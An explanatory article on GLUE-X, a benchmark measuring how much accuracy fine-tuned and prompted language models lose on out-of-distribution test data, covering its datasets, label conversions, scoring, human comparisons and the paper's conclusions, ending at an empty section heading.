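# GLUE-X, a benchmark for out-of-distribution generalization in language models

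## What GLUE-X tests and how its test sets were built

GLUE-X is a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing language models. It measures how much of its accuracy a model keeps when the test data come from a different source than the training data. Linyi Yang, Shuibai Zhang, Yue Zhang and six co-authors built it. Most of them were at Westlake University in China, and the rest were at Central South University and Microsoft Research Asia. They posted a first version of the paper in November 2022 and published a heavily revised one in July 2023 in the *Findings* volume of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual conference.

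GLUE-X is named after an older benchmark, GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built GLUE from existing datasets. It has nine English tasks, each with fixed training data, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems. One task is to tell whether a sentence from a film review is favourable, and another is to tell whether two questions mean the same thing. The systems are usually pre-trained language models, networks that have first learned from large amounts of general text. Researchers then fine-tune them, meaning they continue training all of a model's weights on labelled examples of one task.

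Scores on GLUE rose quickly. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated average human performance at 87.1. The best system at the time scored 83.9, up from 70.0 at GLUE's launch. By 2023, more than 20 single models had beaten the human baseline, according to *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). That baseline is low because Nangia and Bowman hired non-experts, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) calls the human baselines on such benchmarks unreliable.

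A deeper reason to distrust the leaderboard is that GLUE mostly tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, an in-distribution (ID) test, and a model can pass such a test by using shortcuts. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, showed how this happens in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model can get this pair right by assuming that a premise implies any sentence made up of the premise's words, but the same rule gives the wrong answer if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In the training set of MNLI, GLUE's largest inference task, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 examples that support the rule and only 261 that contradict it. Training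 on this mixture does little to correct the rule, and a test set with the same mixture will not reveal that a model relies on it.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test keeps the task and labels of the training data but takes its examples from elsewhere. For a model fine-tuned on SST-2, GLUE's collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, new film-review sentences make an in-distribution (ID) test, and product reviews from an online shop make an OOD test. "Unpredictable" is often praise for a film's plot but rarely for a kettle, so a model that relies on film critics' vocabulary will lose points on the product reviews. In this set-up, called single-source domain generalization, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on others, without using any data from those others in training, labelled or unlabelled. A source here is a dataset, which can include several genres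 of writing, as MNLI's training set does with five.

### Earlier tests of the same kind

Yang and colleagues present GLUE-X as the first attempt at a unified benchmark for out-of-distribution generalization in language tasks. Earlier studies had already tested models on data that differed from their training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on one inference dataset, tested them on another, and found an average loss of 24.9 points. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used seven datasets for sentiment, sentence similarity, reading comprehension and inference. They split some datasets by topic, such as restaurant reviews by cuisine, and paired others, such as short reviews by film critics with full-length reviews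 by ordinary viewers.

GLUE-X covers eight of GLUE's nine tasks, including grammatical acceptability and paraphrase, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out. It also includes a human comparison, for which annotators labelled samples of the same OOD data. This comparison matters more than the wider coverage. A model may score lower on new data because it is brittle or because the data is harder for everyone, and nobody can tell which without a human score.

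AdvGLUE estimates how much deliberately adversarial text can lower a model's score, whereas GLUE-X was meant to measure performance on ordinary text from sources other than the training data. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) also kept GLUE's training data, for five of its tasks. Most of its test items are GLUE development examples that were edited with synonyms, typos ("foolish" becomes "fo01ish") and irrelevant insertions until models failed on them. The rest are examples that people wrote to make models fail. The average score of ELECTRA-large, a strong model, fell from 93.16 to 41.69.

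### From GLUE to GLUE-X

Yang and colleagues kept GLUE's training data and metrics. Most tasks use accuracy. The two paraphrase tasks add F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, and the similarity task uses correlation with human ratings. The acceptability task uses the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for uninformed guessing and 1 for perfect prediction, even when one label is much more common.

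The researchers then dropped WNLI, a task about what a pronoun refers to, because it has too little in-domain data. It has 634 training examples, and a quirk in its development set causes models that memorize the training data to give wrong answers. For each of the other eight tasks, they looked for datasets from other domains with the same set of labels. They converted the data where the labels or format did not match.

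| GLUE task | What the model decides | Training examples | OOD test sets, with number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is the review positive or negative? | 67,000 | IMDB 50,000; Yelp 598,000; Amazon 4,000,000; Flipkart 205,041 |
| CoLA | Is the sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | Grammar Test 304,277 |
| STS-B | How similar in meaning are two sentences? | 7,000 | SICK 9,840 |
| MNLI | Does the premise imply the hypothesis, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | MNLI-mismatched 9,832; SNLI 570,152; SICK 9,840 |
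| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | 105,000 | NewsQA (reconstructed) 119,525 |
| RTE | Does the premise imply the hypothesis or not? | 2,500 | SciTail 26,527; HANS 60,000 |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | QQP 404,276; Twitter 16,777 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | MRPC 4,076; Twitter 16,777 |

GLUE-X has 14 distinct OOD datasets, although the abstract of the 2023 paper gives the number as 15. The table lists 16 pairings of a task with a test set, but SICK and Twitter each appear twice. The project's code repository also gives 14. The 15 may come from counting SICK twice, because it serves two tasks with different labels. It may also be a leftover, since the paper's prose still lists RTE as a test set, though it was used as one only in the first version.

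The test sets vary widely in size. Amazon accounts for nearly two thirds of the roughly 6.4 million distinct items, while MRPC supplies about 4,000. Several of the sets are entire corpora, including the portions their creators meant for training. SNLI's 570,152 pairs, for example, include its 550,152 training pairs. This is harmless as long as no model has trained on those pairs, but Wang and colleagues recommended SNLI to GLUE entrants as extra training data for MNLI. A model whose developers took that advice has already trained on most of one of MNLI's three OOD test sets.

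### The three conversions

CoLA needed the most work because natural text contains few unacceptable sentences. Yang and colleagues collected high-school English exams from Koolearn, a Chinese education website. The exams consist of multiple-choice, fill-in-the-blank questions. They filled in correct answers to create acceptable examples and incorrect answers to create unacceptable ones. One unacceptable example is "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't."

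This is a reasonable way to get 304,277 labelled items, but it changes what "acceptable" means. Warstadt, Singh and Bowman (2018), in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*, built CoLA from example sentences in linguistics publications, where each unacceptable sentence tends to break one identifiable rule of grammar ("Maryann should leaving"). They deliberately removed sentences that are merely odd given world knowledge, and sentences that break only rules people learn at school. English exams test school rules by design, and often test vocabulary and whether a sentence makes sense. One of the acceptable examples in the GLUE-X paper calls a young man the CEO of a company and continues: "In other words, he is in charge of the company." The gap in that question was very likely the linking phrase. Filling it with "on the contrary" would give a wrong exam answer but a grammatical sentence.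 A model that had learned CoLA's notion of acceptability perfectly would label that sentence acceptable and be marked wrong.

The class balance may also differ between CoLA and Grammar Test. In CoLA, 70.5 per cent of sentences are acceptable. A multiple-choice question has one right answer and several wrong ones, so if every option became an item, most Grammar Test sentences would be unacceptable. Yang and colleagues do not report the proportion.

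CoLA's ID test also includes a mild change of source, from one linguist's examples to another's. About half of its development set (516 of 1,043 sentences) comes from six publications that aren't used in the training set.

Wang and colleagues made QNLI for GLUE by converting a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, pairing each question with single sentences from its paragraph. They chose the pairs so that the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer about half the time, which stops a model from succeeding on similarity alone. Yang and colleagues converted NewsQA, a reading-comprehension dataset about news articles, to the same format, but they do not say whether they balanced the pairs in the same way. If they did not, QNLI and NewsQA differ in how useful similarity is as a clue, as well as in whether the text comes from an encyclopedia or the news.

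The conversion of SICK changes the data least, but the reason for it is the hardest to understand. SICK has decimal ratings of how similar two sentences are, and Yang and colleagues rounded them to whole numbers from 0 to 4 to match the classification tasks. But GLUE treats STS-B as a regression task and scores it by correlation, which doesn't need classes. STS-B's ratings run from 1 to 5, but a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. The rounding does, because it makes ratings of 2.6 and 3.4 equal, so even a model that reproduced the original ratings exactly would fall short of a perfect score.

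### How well the test sets fit

Labels carry over best between datasets in GLUE-X's sentiment task, because "positive" and "negative" mean much the same in reviews of films, restaurants and products. In the other tasks, how well the labels match varies a good deal.

MNLI-mismatched is already part of GLUE, which scores MNLI both on the genres in its training set and on five others, such as fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, included the mismatched genres to test transfer, which turned out to be easy. ESIM, one of the strongest inference models of the time, scored 72.3 per cent on the familiar genres and 72.1 on the others. An advantage of this set is that crowdworkers wrote both halves by the same procedure, so any drop would be due to genre alone. But because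 there is hardly any drop, including the set makes models look more robust on MNLI than the other two sets would.

SICK has the opposite fault. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis fine-tuned BERT, Google's pre-trained model, on MNLI, where it scored 84.0 per cent. It scored 80.4 per cent on SNLI, whose annotators had worked from very similar instructions, but only 55.0 per cent on SICK. Software assembled SICK's sentence pairs, and the dataset seems to use a narrower, more strictly logical definition of contradiction. Some of the 29-point drop from MNLI to SICK is probably due to this difference in definition.

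HANS is the most questionable choice because it is not a natural domain. McCoy and colleagues generated it from templates to catch models using the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the items. All four models they had trained on MNLI were nearly perfect on that half and mostly below 10 per cent on the other, where guessing would give 50. HANS is therefore an excellent diagnostic, but it is also the kind of challenge set from which Yang and colleagues distinguish their own work, which they describe as an evaluation on "genuine data".

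To be fair to the models, McCoy and colleagues built HANS using only verbs that appear at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every relevant construction. That safeguard no longer holds in GLUE-X, which uses HANS to test models trained on RTE, a dataset with 2,500 training examples. GLUE-X also lists 60,000 items for HANS, while McCoy and colleagues describe an evaluation set of 30,000. The other 30,000 are probably the similar data they made to supplement training.

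MRPC and QQP are the two paraphrase tasks, and each serves as the out-of-distribution test set for the other. Paraphrases make up 68 per cent of the pairs in MRPC but only 37 per cent in QQP. A model that has learned the label proportions of one will therefore guess wrong too often on the other, however well it understands meaning. This is still a failure to generalize, since deployed systems often encounter changed proportions, but it is different from being unable to understand news or questions.

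### What changed after the first version

Several of these choices improve on the first version of *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which capped each test set at 6,000 items and left the QNLI column empty. It reported 13 OOD datasets, but its table has 17 pairings and 11 distinct datasets.

The first version's serious flaw was that it treated entailment and paraphrase as one task. It used RTE, MRPC and QQP to test one another, and HANS to test all three. As a result, six of the 17 pairings tested a model trained on one task with data from the other. Both tasks have two labels, but the labels mean different things. For example, HANS correctly labels "The banker near the judge saw the actor" as entailing "The banker saw the actor". The two sentences are not paraphrases, because the second omits the judge, so a paraphrase model that correctly answered "no" would have been marked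 wrong.

The published version removed all six. SciTail became the natural-text test for RTE. Yang and colleagues also added Twitter pairs to the paraphrase tasks, added Flipkart and NewsQA, and replaced the samples with full datasets. Using the full datasets raised the computing time for running BERT-large on the tests from 4 GPU hours to 240. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and a GLUE-X average from the 2022 posting covers seven tasks, three of them with largely different tests.

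## How models and people were scored, and how far scores fell

The published paper reports results for 21 models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 of them on GLUE's training data. For the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, they used in-context learning, which means putting a few examples in the prompt instead of training the model on the task.

### From training to a score

Yang and colleagues used grid search to choose the fine-tuning settings, chiefly the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). For each model and task, they trained with several combinations of settings. They used only ID data to pick the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and then tested it on the OOD sets without further training.

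The ID scores come from GLUE's validation sets, which were apparently also used to choose which checkpoint to keep. If so, each ID score is the best of several attempts, which inflates it relative to the OOD scores and makes the measured fall slightly too large. The effect is probably greatest on RTE, because its validation set has only 277 items and one lucky answer adds 0.36 points.

For a task with two metrics, such as accuracy and F1, the score is their mean. A model's overall score is the mean of its eight task scores. Most tasks have several OOD sets, and the paper does not state whether larger sets count for more. The scores suggest that they don't. The smallest GPT-2 model scored 86.02 on sentiment in an intermediate preprint, before Yang and colleagues added the Flipkart reviews, and 82.46 afterwards. If the four sentiment sets have equal weight, GPT-2 got about 72 per cent of the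 Flipkart reviews right. If every review had equal weight, Flipkart would make up only 4 per cent of the total, and GPT-2 would have had to get about 98 per cent of it wrong. With equal weights for each set, SICK counts as much towards the MNLI score as the far larger SNLI, and HANS makes up half of the RTE score.

Two further measures describe how a model's scores hold up. One is the decay ratio:

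decay ratio = 100 × (ID score − OOD score) / ID score

ELECTRA-large, the best of the fine-tuned models, averages 89.18 on in-distribution data and 74.62 on out-of-distribution data, a drop of 14.56 points, or 16.33 per cent.

The other measure is the Friedman rank, a model's average place across the eight tasks. On OOD data, ELECTRA-large comes first on SST-2, QQP, STS-B and CoLA, second on RTE, third on MNLI and QNLI, and fifth on MRPC, which gives it a Friedman rank of 2.13. Ranks ignore the margins between models, so they are a useful check on the average scores. T5-large's average is 1.81 points lower than ELECTRA-large's, and about four fifths of that gap comes from CoLA, but its Friedman rank of 2.38 is almost as good.

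### The fine-tuned models

All 19 models lost a substantial part of their score. The table lists 12 of the models, ordered by OOD score. Parameters are a model's adjustable weights.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | ID | OOD | Fall in points | Decay ratio | Friedman rank, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-large | 334 | 89.18 | 74.62 | 14.56 | 16.33% | 2.13 |
| T5-large | 738 | 87.70 | 72.81 | 14.89 | 16.98% | 2.38 |
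| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 87.83 | 71.62 | 16.21 | 18.46% | 4.00 |
| BART-large | 406 | 87.05 | 70.38 | 16.67 | 19.15% | 5.00 |
| T5-base | 223 | 85.92 | 70.05 | 15.87 | 18.47% | 5.88 |
| ELECTRA-base | 109 | 85.92 | 67.78 | 18.14 | 21.11% | 9.63 |
| GPT2-large | 774 | 83.57 | 66.46 | 17.11 | 20.47% | 10.88 |
| BERT-large | 335 | 83.26 | 65.80 | 17.46 | 20.97% | 11.38 |
| T5-small | 61 | 80.35 | 65.43 | 14.92 | 18.57% | 12.63 |
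| BERT-base | 109 | 82.08 | 64.10 | 17.98 | 21.91% | 13.88 |
| DistilBERT-base | 66 | 80.21 | 61.94 | 18.27 | 22.78% | 17.75 |
| GPT-2 | 124 | 79.30 | 61.16 | 18.14 | 22.88% | 18.13 |

The mean decay ratio over all 19 models is 20.05 per cent. The best and worst models are 9.9 points apart on ID data and 13.5 points apart on OOD data, so GLUE-X separates the models more widely than GLUE does.

A model's decay ratio depends on its ID score as well as on how many points it loses. T5-small and T5-large lose almost exactly the same number of points, but T5-small has the higher ratio because its ID score is lower. Small differences in the OOD column deserve little weight, because Yang and colleagues give one figure per model and task and don't indicate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. For example, ALBERT-base, ELECTRA-small and GPT2-medium are within 0.3 points of one another.

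### Where ELECTRA-large lost its points

The average fall of 14.56 points conceals very different results on the eight tasks.

| Task | ID | OOD | Fall in points | Share of total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 97.25 | 94.67 | 2.58 | 2% |
| STS-B (similarity) | 88.06 | 81.14 | 6.92 | 6% |
| RTE (inference) | 88.45 | 78.74 | 9.71 | 8% |
| MNLI (inference) | 89.29 | 76.94 | 12.35 | 11% |
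| QQP (paraphrase) | 89.84 | 77.24 | 12.60 | 11% |
| QNLI (answers to questions) | 93.65 | 80.44 | 13.21 | 11% |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 92.60 | 69.96 | 22.64 | 19% |
| CoLA (acceptability) | 74.33 | 37.85 | 36.48 | 31% |

CoLA and MRPC together account for half of the drop in scores. Every model is weakest on CoLA, where several fall to near chance. T5-small, for example, drops from 43.88 to 10.55.

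CoLA's share of the total fall is partly due to its metric. On a task with two equally common labels, a model that guesses gets about 50 on accuracy but 0 on the Matthews correlation, so the same loss of skill lowers the score more on CoLA. If CoLA's labels were equally common and errors were split evenly between them, the Matthews correlation would be twice the accuracy minus one, and ELECTRA-large's accuracy would fall from 87 to 69 per cent. That is a fall of 18 points instead of 36, and it would reduce CoLA's share of the total from 31 to about 19 per cent. The conversion is rough because most of CoLA's sentences are acceptable, but the headline average would look noticeably better with a different metric.

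The MNLI figure, by contrast, understates the fall, because one of its three OOD sets is MNLI-mismatched, on which models tend to do about as well as on the ID set. If ELECTRA-large did too, its average on the other two sets, SNLI and SICK, was about 71, a fall of 18.5 points, compared with 12.35 across all three sets.

### People on the same data

To find out how hard the OOD sets are for people, Yang and colleagues had a crowdsourcing company recruit annotators with an undergraduate degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. They read instructions and a few examples from the ID dataset, then labelled 1,000 items from each OOD dataset. Two people labelled each item, except on SICK, where ten did. Agreement between annotators averaged 0.857. The paper does not explain how two conflicting labels became one answer, and the method used could easily move the human score by a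 few points.

People averaged 80.14, 5.5 points more than ELECTRA-large. They beat the best model on five of the eight tasks: MNLI, RTE, MRPC, QQP and CoLA. Much of the lead comes from CoLA, where people scored 58.98 and ELECTRA-large scored 37.85. Without CoLA, people average 83.2 and ELECTRA-large averages 79.9, a gap of 3.3 points.

On three of the eight tasks, the gap between people and models is too small to show which did better. On QNLI, T5-large scores 81.72 and people score 81.10, but the human score comes from a sample of 1,000 items, so chance could shift it by about 2.4 points in either direction. The human lead on QQP (1.2 points) and the human deficit on STS-B (0.9 points) are similarly uncertain. Of the other five tasks, people do clearly better on four and models on one, sentiment.

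### How far people fell

Yang and colleagues also give a human ID score of 87.10 and a human decay ratio of 7.82 per cent. They do not give a source for the ID score, and their own annotators labelled only OOD data. It is almost certainly GLUE's leaderboard baseline, the 87.1 that Nangia and Bowman measured in 2019. That average includes a score of 95.9 on WNLI, which GLUE-X dropped. Over the remaining eight tasks, the baseline is about 85.9, so the human score falls by 5.75 points, or 6.7 per cent. Even without this correction, the printed ratio is slightly off, since a fall from 87.10 to the human OOD score of 80.14 is 7.99 per cent.

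The corrected baseline lets us compare the human and model results task by task. The last column is ELECTRA-large's fall minus the human fall, so a positive number means the model's score fell more.

| Task | People on GLUE | People on OOD data | Human fall | Extra fall of ELECTRA-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.80 | 92.36 | 5.44 | −2.86 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 80.28 | 12.37 | −5.45 |
| RTE | 93.60 | 86.53 | 7.07 | 2.64 |
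| MNLI | 92.00 | 84.13 | 7.87 | 4.48 |
| QQP | 69.95 | 78.46 | −8.51 | 21.11 |
| QNLI | 91.20 | 81.10 | 10.10 | 3.11 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 79.31 | 4.24 | 18.40 |
| CoLA | 66.40 | 58.98 | 7.42 | 29.06 |
| Average | 85.89 | 80.14 | 5.75 | 8.81 |

ELECTRA-large scores 3.3 points higher than people on GLUE's own data and 5.5 points lower on the out-of-distribution data. Almost all of this reversal comes from three of the eight tasks, CoLA and the two paraphrase tasks, so the claim that models are far more brittle than people depends on those three. On the other five tasks, people lost 8.6 points on average and ELECTRA-large lost 9.0.

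The human result for one of those three, QQP, is suspect. People did better on its OOD sets than on QQP itself, and a change of domain should not raise scores. Nangia and Bowman had trouble writing short instructions that matched QQP's labels, and they thought more examples might have helped their annotators. The low human score on QQP probably reflects unclear labels, and it accounts for much of the 21-point difference in that row.

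The two human scores also come from different people and procedures. For GLUE, Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of five crowdworkers on up to 500 items per task. Voting cancels out many individual mistakes, which favours the GLUE score, but GLUE-X's annotators were better qualified. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so the drop in human scores could be a few points more or less than 5.75.

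### A human score that kept changing

In the intermediate preprint, people averaged 81.31, which was 11.63 points above ELECTRA-large. That version still tested paraphrase models on entailment data and entailment models on paraphrase data. When Yang and colleagues removed those tests, ELECTRA-large gained about 16 points on each of the two paraphrase tasks and 7 on RTE. This change in the tests removed more than half of the human lead. The model itself had not improved, since its in-distribution scores are identical in both versions.

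Human scores rose 3.1 points on RTE but fell 5.4 on MRPC and 7.0 on QQP. People had scored 84.70 on MRPC's old tests and 85.43 on QQP's, although anyone following paraphrase instructions should have done badly on the entailment labels in those tests, as the models did. The most likely explanation is that the annotators knew they were supposed to judge entailment. The models did not have access to that information, which would make the comparison behind the 11.63-point lead unfair.

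Yang and colleagues write in a footnote that they are still adjusting the human results for RTE, MRPC and QQP and will update them in the next version. MRPC and QQP together account for more than half of ELECTRA-large's extra fall compared with humans, so a further revision could change the comparison considerably.

The published paper also still contains some old numbers. An appendix table lists the earlier human scores for the three tasks next to the new average of 80.14, but those scores average 81.31. The main text gives the human lead as 6.69, which is the old human average minus the new model score. With the current figures, the lead is 5.52.

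### GPT-3 and GPT-3.5

For the two OpenAI models, Yang and colleagues put one randomly chosen example of each label in the prompt and collected answers to 1,000 items per task. GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) averaged 76.49 on in-distribution data and 64.98 on out-of-distribution data. GPT-3.5 (gpt-3.5-turbo) averaged 78.39 and 66.90.

The scores of these models fell by 11.51 and 11.49 points, or about 15.0 and 14.7 per cent. The paper reports the point differences as "decay ratios" and compares them with 7.82 for people. The percentages are roughly twice the corrected human figure, but still lower than the ratio of any fine-tuned model, the lowest of which is ELECTRA-large's 16.33.

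The fall probably doesn't mean the same thing for a prompted model, though. Fine-tuning on 393,000 MNLI examples can teach a model the quirks of that dataset, while three examples in a prompt can teach it very little. When GPT-3.5 does worse on an OOD set, it is more likely because the set is harder or its labels follow different rules. GPT-3.5 scored 24.2 points lower on Grammar Test, the OOD set made from English exams, than on CoLA. That drop is two thirds the size of ELECTRA-large's, which suggests that much of the CoLA drop would occur without fine-tuning on CoLA. On sentiment, GPT-3.5 scored 95.75 on ID data and 95.92 on OOD data, higher than any fine-tuned model.

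GPT-3.5's OOD average would put it in ninth place, between ELECTRA-base and GPT2-large. Yang and colleagues describe it as slightly below ELECTRA-large, but they use ELECTRA-large's old score of 69.68, and GPT-3.5 is 7.7 points below the current one. They also caution that comparing prompting with fine-tuning is not fair, and that the OpenAI models may have seen the test data during pre-training.

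### Scores from different versions

In the first version, from November 2022, RoBERTa-large led with 65.10, but ELECTRA was not among the models, and this score is not comparable with later ones. In the intermediate preprint, RoBERTa-large scored 67.03 and came third behind ELECTRA-large and T5-large. It stayed third in the published version with 71.62. This 4.6-point rise came entirely from changes to the tests, since RoBERTa-large's ID scores did not change between the two later versions.

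## What the results show about the causes of the drop

Yang and colleagues draw five conclusions about why some models and tasks lose more points than others. They report every model's ID and OOD scores on every task, so readers can check most of the conclusions. The claim that ID and OOD scores rise together has the strongest support, and it holds even on the one task that the paper treats as an exception. The claim that more distant data cause larger drops has the weakest support.

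### Distance between datasets

Yang and colleagues write that scores fall further as the shift between training and test data grows. Testing this requires a measure of the shift that does not depend on the scores. They use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples of text. A pre-trained model such as RoBERTa-base first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, its features. A function *k*, called the kernel, then rates how similar two such lists are. For *m* sentences *x* from one dataset and *n* sentences *y* from another, the formula is:

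MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first two sums exclude pairs of a sentence with itself. MMD² is the average similarity within the first dataset, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If both samples come from the same source, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.4 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.4. The paper does not name its kernel, so its values are meaningful only relative to one another.

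The table sets these distances beside the decay ratio of the 19 fine-tuned models' mean score on each task.

| Task | Distance from training data to each OOD set | Decay ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Grammar Test 0.23 | 68% |
| MRPC | Twitter 1.1; QQP 1.3 | 28% |
| QQP | Twitter 0.66; MRPC 1.3 | 23% |
| QNLI | NewsQA 0.2 | 15% |
| STS-B | SICK 1.3 | 14% |
| MNLI | MNLI-mismatched 0.037; SNLI 0.56; SICK 2.0 | 14% |
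| RTE | SciTail 0.48; HANS 2.6 | 10% |
| SST-2 | Flipkart 1.1; Yelp 2.2; Amazon 2.3; IMDB 2.4 | 3% |

The results give no support to the claim that larger distances cause larger drops. CoLA has one of the smallest average distances and by far the largest drop, while SST-2 has the largest average distance and the smallest drop. Across the eight tasks, the correlation between average distance and decay ratio is about −0.64 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that tasks with larger distances tended to have smaller drops. Without CoLA, the correlation is still about −0.45. Eight tasks are too few to establish that distance reduces the drop, which would be a strange result.

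Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results on CoLA to its test set, which they say "holds the biggest difference with training data", but both of their own measures contradict this. One of them is vocabulary overlap, which is second-highest of all 16 pairings for CoLA and Grammar Test (0.28) and lowest for SST-2 and the Amazon reviews (0.011).

The likely reason is that MMD compares only the inputs, not their labels. Sentiment labels carry over from critics' remarks to customer reviews, even if RoBERTa's features for the texts are very different, whereas CoLA and Grammar Test contain similar English but apply different standards of acceptability. A wrong exam answer may also differ from the correct one by only a word or two, which flips the label but barely changes the features.

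Within a single task, distance sometimes predicts the drop better. It ranks MNLI's three test sets in the same order as the drops found in earlier tests of other models. But SICK, the furthest set, also differs in its labels, so its drop may come from the labels rather than the distance. For sentiment, distance gets the order wrong again. Flipkart is the nearest set to SST-2, yet the smallest GPT-2 apparently did much worse on it than on the other three on average.

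### Architecture, size and pre-training

Second, Yang and colleagues conclude that a model's architecture, the design of its network, matters more for robustness than its number of parameters. They note that the large, base and small versions of T5 have similar decay ratios (16.98, 18.47 and 18.57 per cent), although the largest has twelve times as many parameters as the smallest. RoBERTa's two versions also have similar ratios.

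ELECTRA is a counterexample. Its large, base and small versions have ratios of 16.33, 21.11 and 20.17 per cent, and this spread is nearly three quarters of the range across all 19 models. Seven families in the full comparison have both a base and a large version.

| Family | Decay ratio, base | Decay ratio, large | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 21.11% | 16.33% | 4.78 |
| T5 | 18.47% | 16.98% | 1.49 |
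| RoBERTa | 19.40% | 18.46% | 0.94 |
| BART | 20.65% | 19.15% | 1.50 |
| XLNet | 21.50% | 19.67% | 1.83 |
| GPT-2 | 22.88% | 20.47% | 2.41 |
| BERT | 21.91% | 20.97% | 0.94 |

In every family, the large version loses a smaller share of its score than the base version, by 2.0 percentage points on average. Models of the same nominal size from different families also differ by 2.0 points on average. On this evidence, family and size matter about equally. The comparison is rough because "large" models range from 334 million to 774 million parameters.

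A bigger problem with the word "architecture" is that model families also differ in what text they were pre-trained on, how much of it, and what they were trained to predict. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa comes close to isolating the effect of pre-training, because RoBERTa uses nearly the same network and differs mainly in being trained longer and on more text. BERT-large scores 65.80 on OOD data and RoBERTa-large scores 71.62. Even RoBERTa-base, with little more than a third of BERT-large's parameters, scores 68.73. Better pre-training raised the score more than tripling BERT's size did, which added only 1.7 points.

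The same difficulty arises with images. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) compared nine image architectures and found OOD errors ranging from 36.4 to 44.3 per cent. They warned that each model came with its own pre-training procedure, which could account for the differences. Yang and colleagues mention both training methods and architecture as ways to improve robustness. Their results give good reason to think that something other than size matters. For instance, ELECTRA-small comes within 1.4 points of GPT2-large with less than a fiftieth of its parameters. But the results can't show that architecture is responsible.

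### Whether ID scores predict OOD scores

If models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, developers can keep working on ordinary test scores and expect robustness to improve too. Otherwise, they may choose the wrong model by relying on those scores. Researchers were debating whether this relationship held for image models when Yang and colleagues built GLUE-X.

Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and tested them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. On some pairs, OOD accuracy rose steadily with ID accuracy. On others, models with almost the same ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracy, or every model failed on the OOD data, or there was no visible pattern. They found no pair on which OOD accuracy systematically fell as ID accuracy rose, so they advised practitioners to concentrate on ID accuracy.

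Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) replied in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such trade-offs exist and that earlier studies had missed them because of the models they sampled. For example, if one kind of object usually appears against a particular background in the training images, and the OOD images reverse the pattern, a model that relies more on the background will do better on ID data and worse on OOD data.

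Their main experiment used Camelyon17, a collection of medical images. They took ten pre-trained networks and retrained each one's last layer many times, with different random starting points and for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The pattern became much clearer when they used a training method that pushes models to rely on different features. When they kept only the versions trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the trade-off was no longer visible. They also found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets, and noticed an inverse pattern in other researchers' results on three language inference benchmarks.

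Yang and colleagues summarize this dispute poorly. They say Teney and colleagues argue that the choice of datasets affects the result, when the main criticism is about the choice of models.

In GLUE-X, average ID and OOD scores are strongly correlated across the 19 fine-tuned models, at about 0.96, and each extra ID point goes with about 1.2 extra OOD points. The correlation is positive on all eight tasks. It is 0.71 on QQP and between 0.85 and 0.98 on six others.

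On MRPC, the remaining task, the published paper's tables give a correlation of about +0.60 between ID and OOD scores, although its text describes them as "inversely correlated". The correlation is weaker than on the other tasks because a few models rank differently on ID and OOD data. T5-small is fifteenth on ID data and second on OOD data, while ELECTRA-base falls from eighth to seventeenth. The correlation is still clearly positive, and excluding GPT-2, the weakest model on MRPC's ID data, hardly changes it.

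The paper's sentence about an inverse correlation is left over from the first version, in which Yang and colleagues tested MRPC models partly on entailment data. Even in that version, the 16 models' scores have a correlation of about 0.03, which is effectively zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that inverse correlations may occur when there are few test samples, but that explanation is also out of date because MRPC's published test sets contain about 421,000 items.

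These results don't refute Teney and colleagues, because GLUE-X includes only the checkpoints with the best ID scores, which is the design they criticize. This design would leave out a checkpoint with a slightly lower ID score and a much higher OOD score. Developers can use the high correlation to choose among finished models, but not to decide when to stop training one. To study that, researchers would need to save several checkpoints from each run and score them all on the OOD sets.

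### Linear probing before fine-tuning

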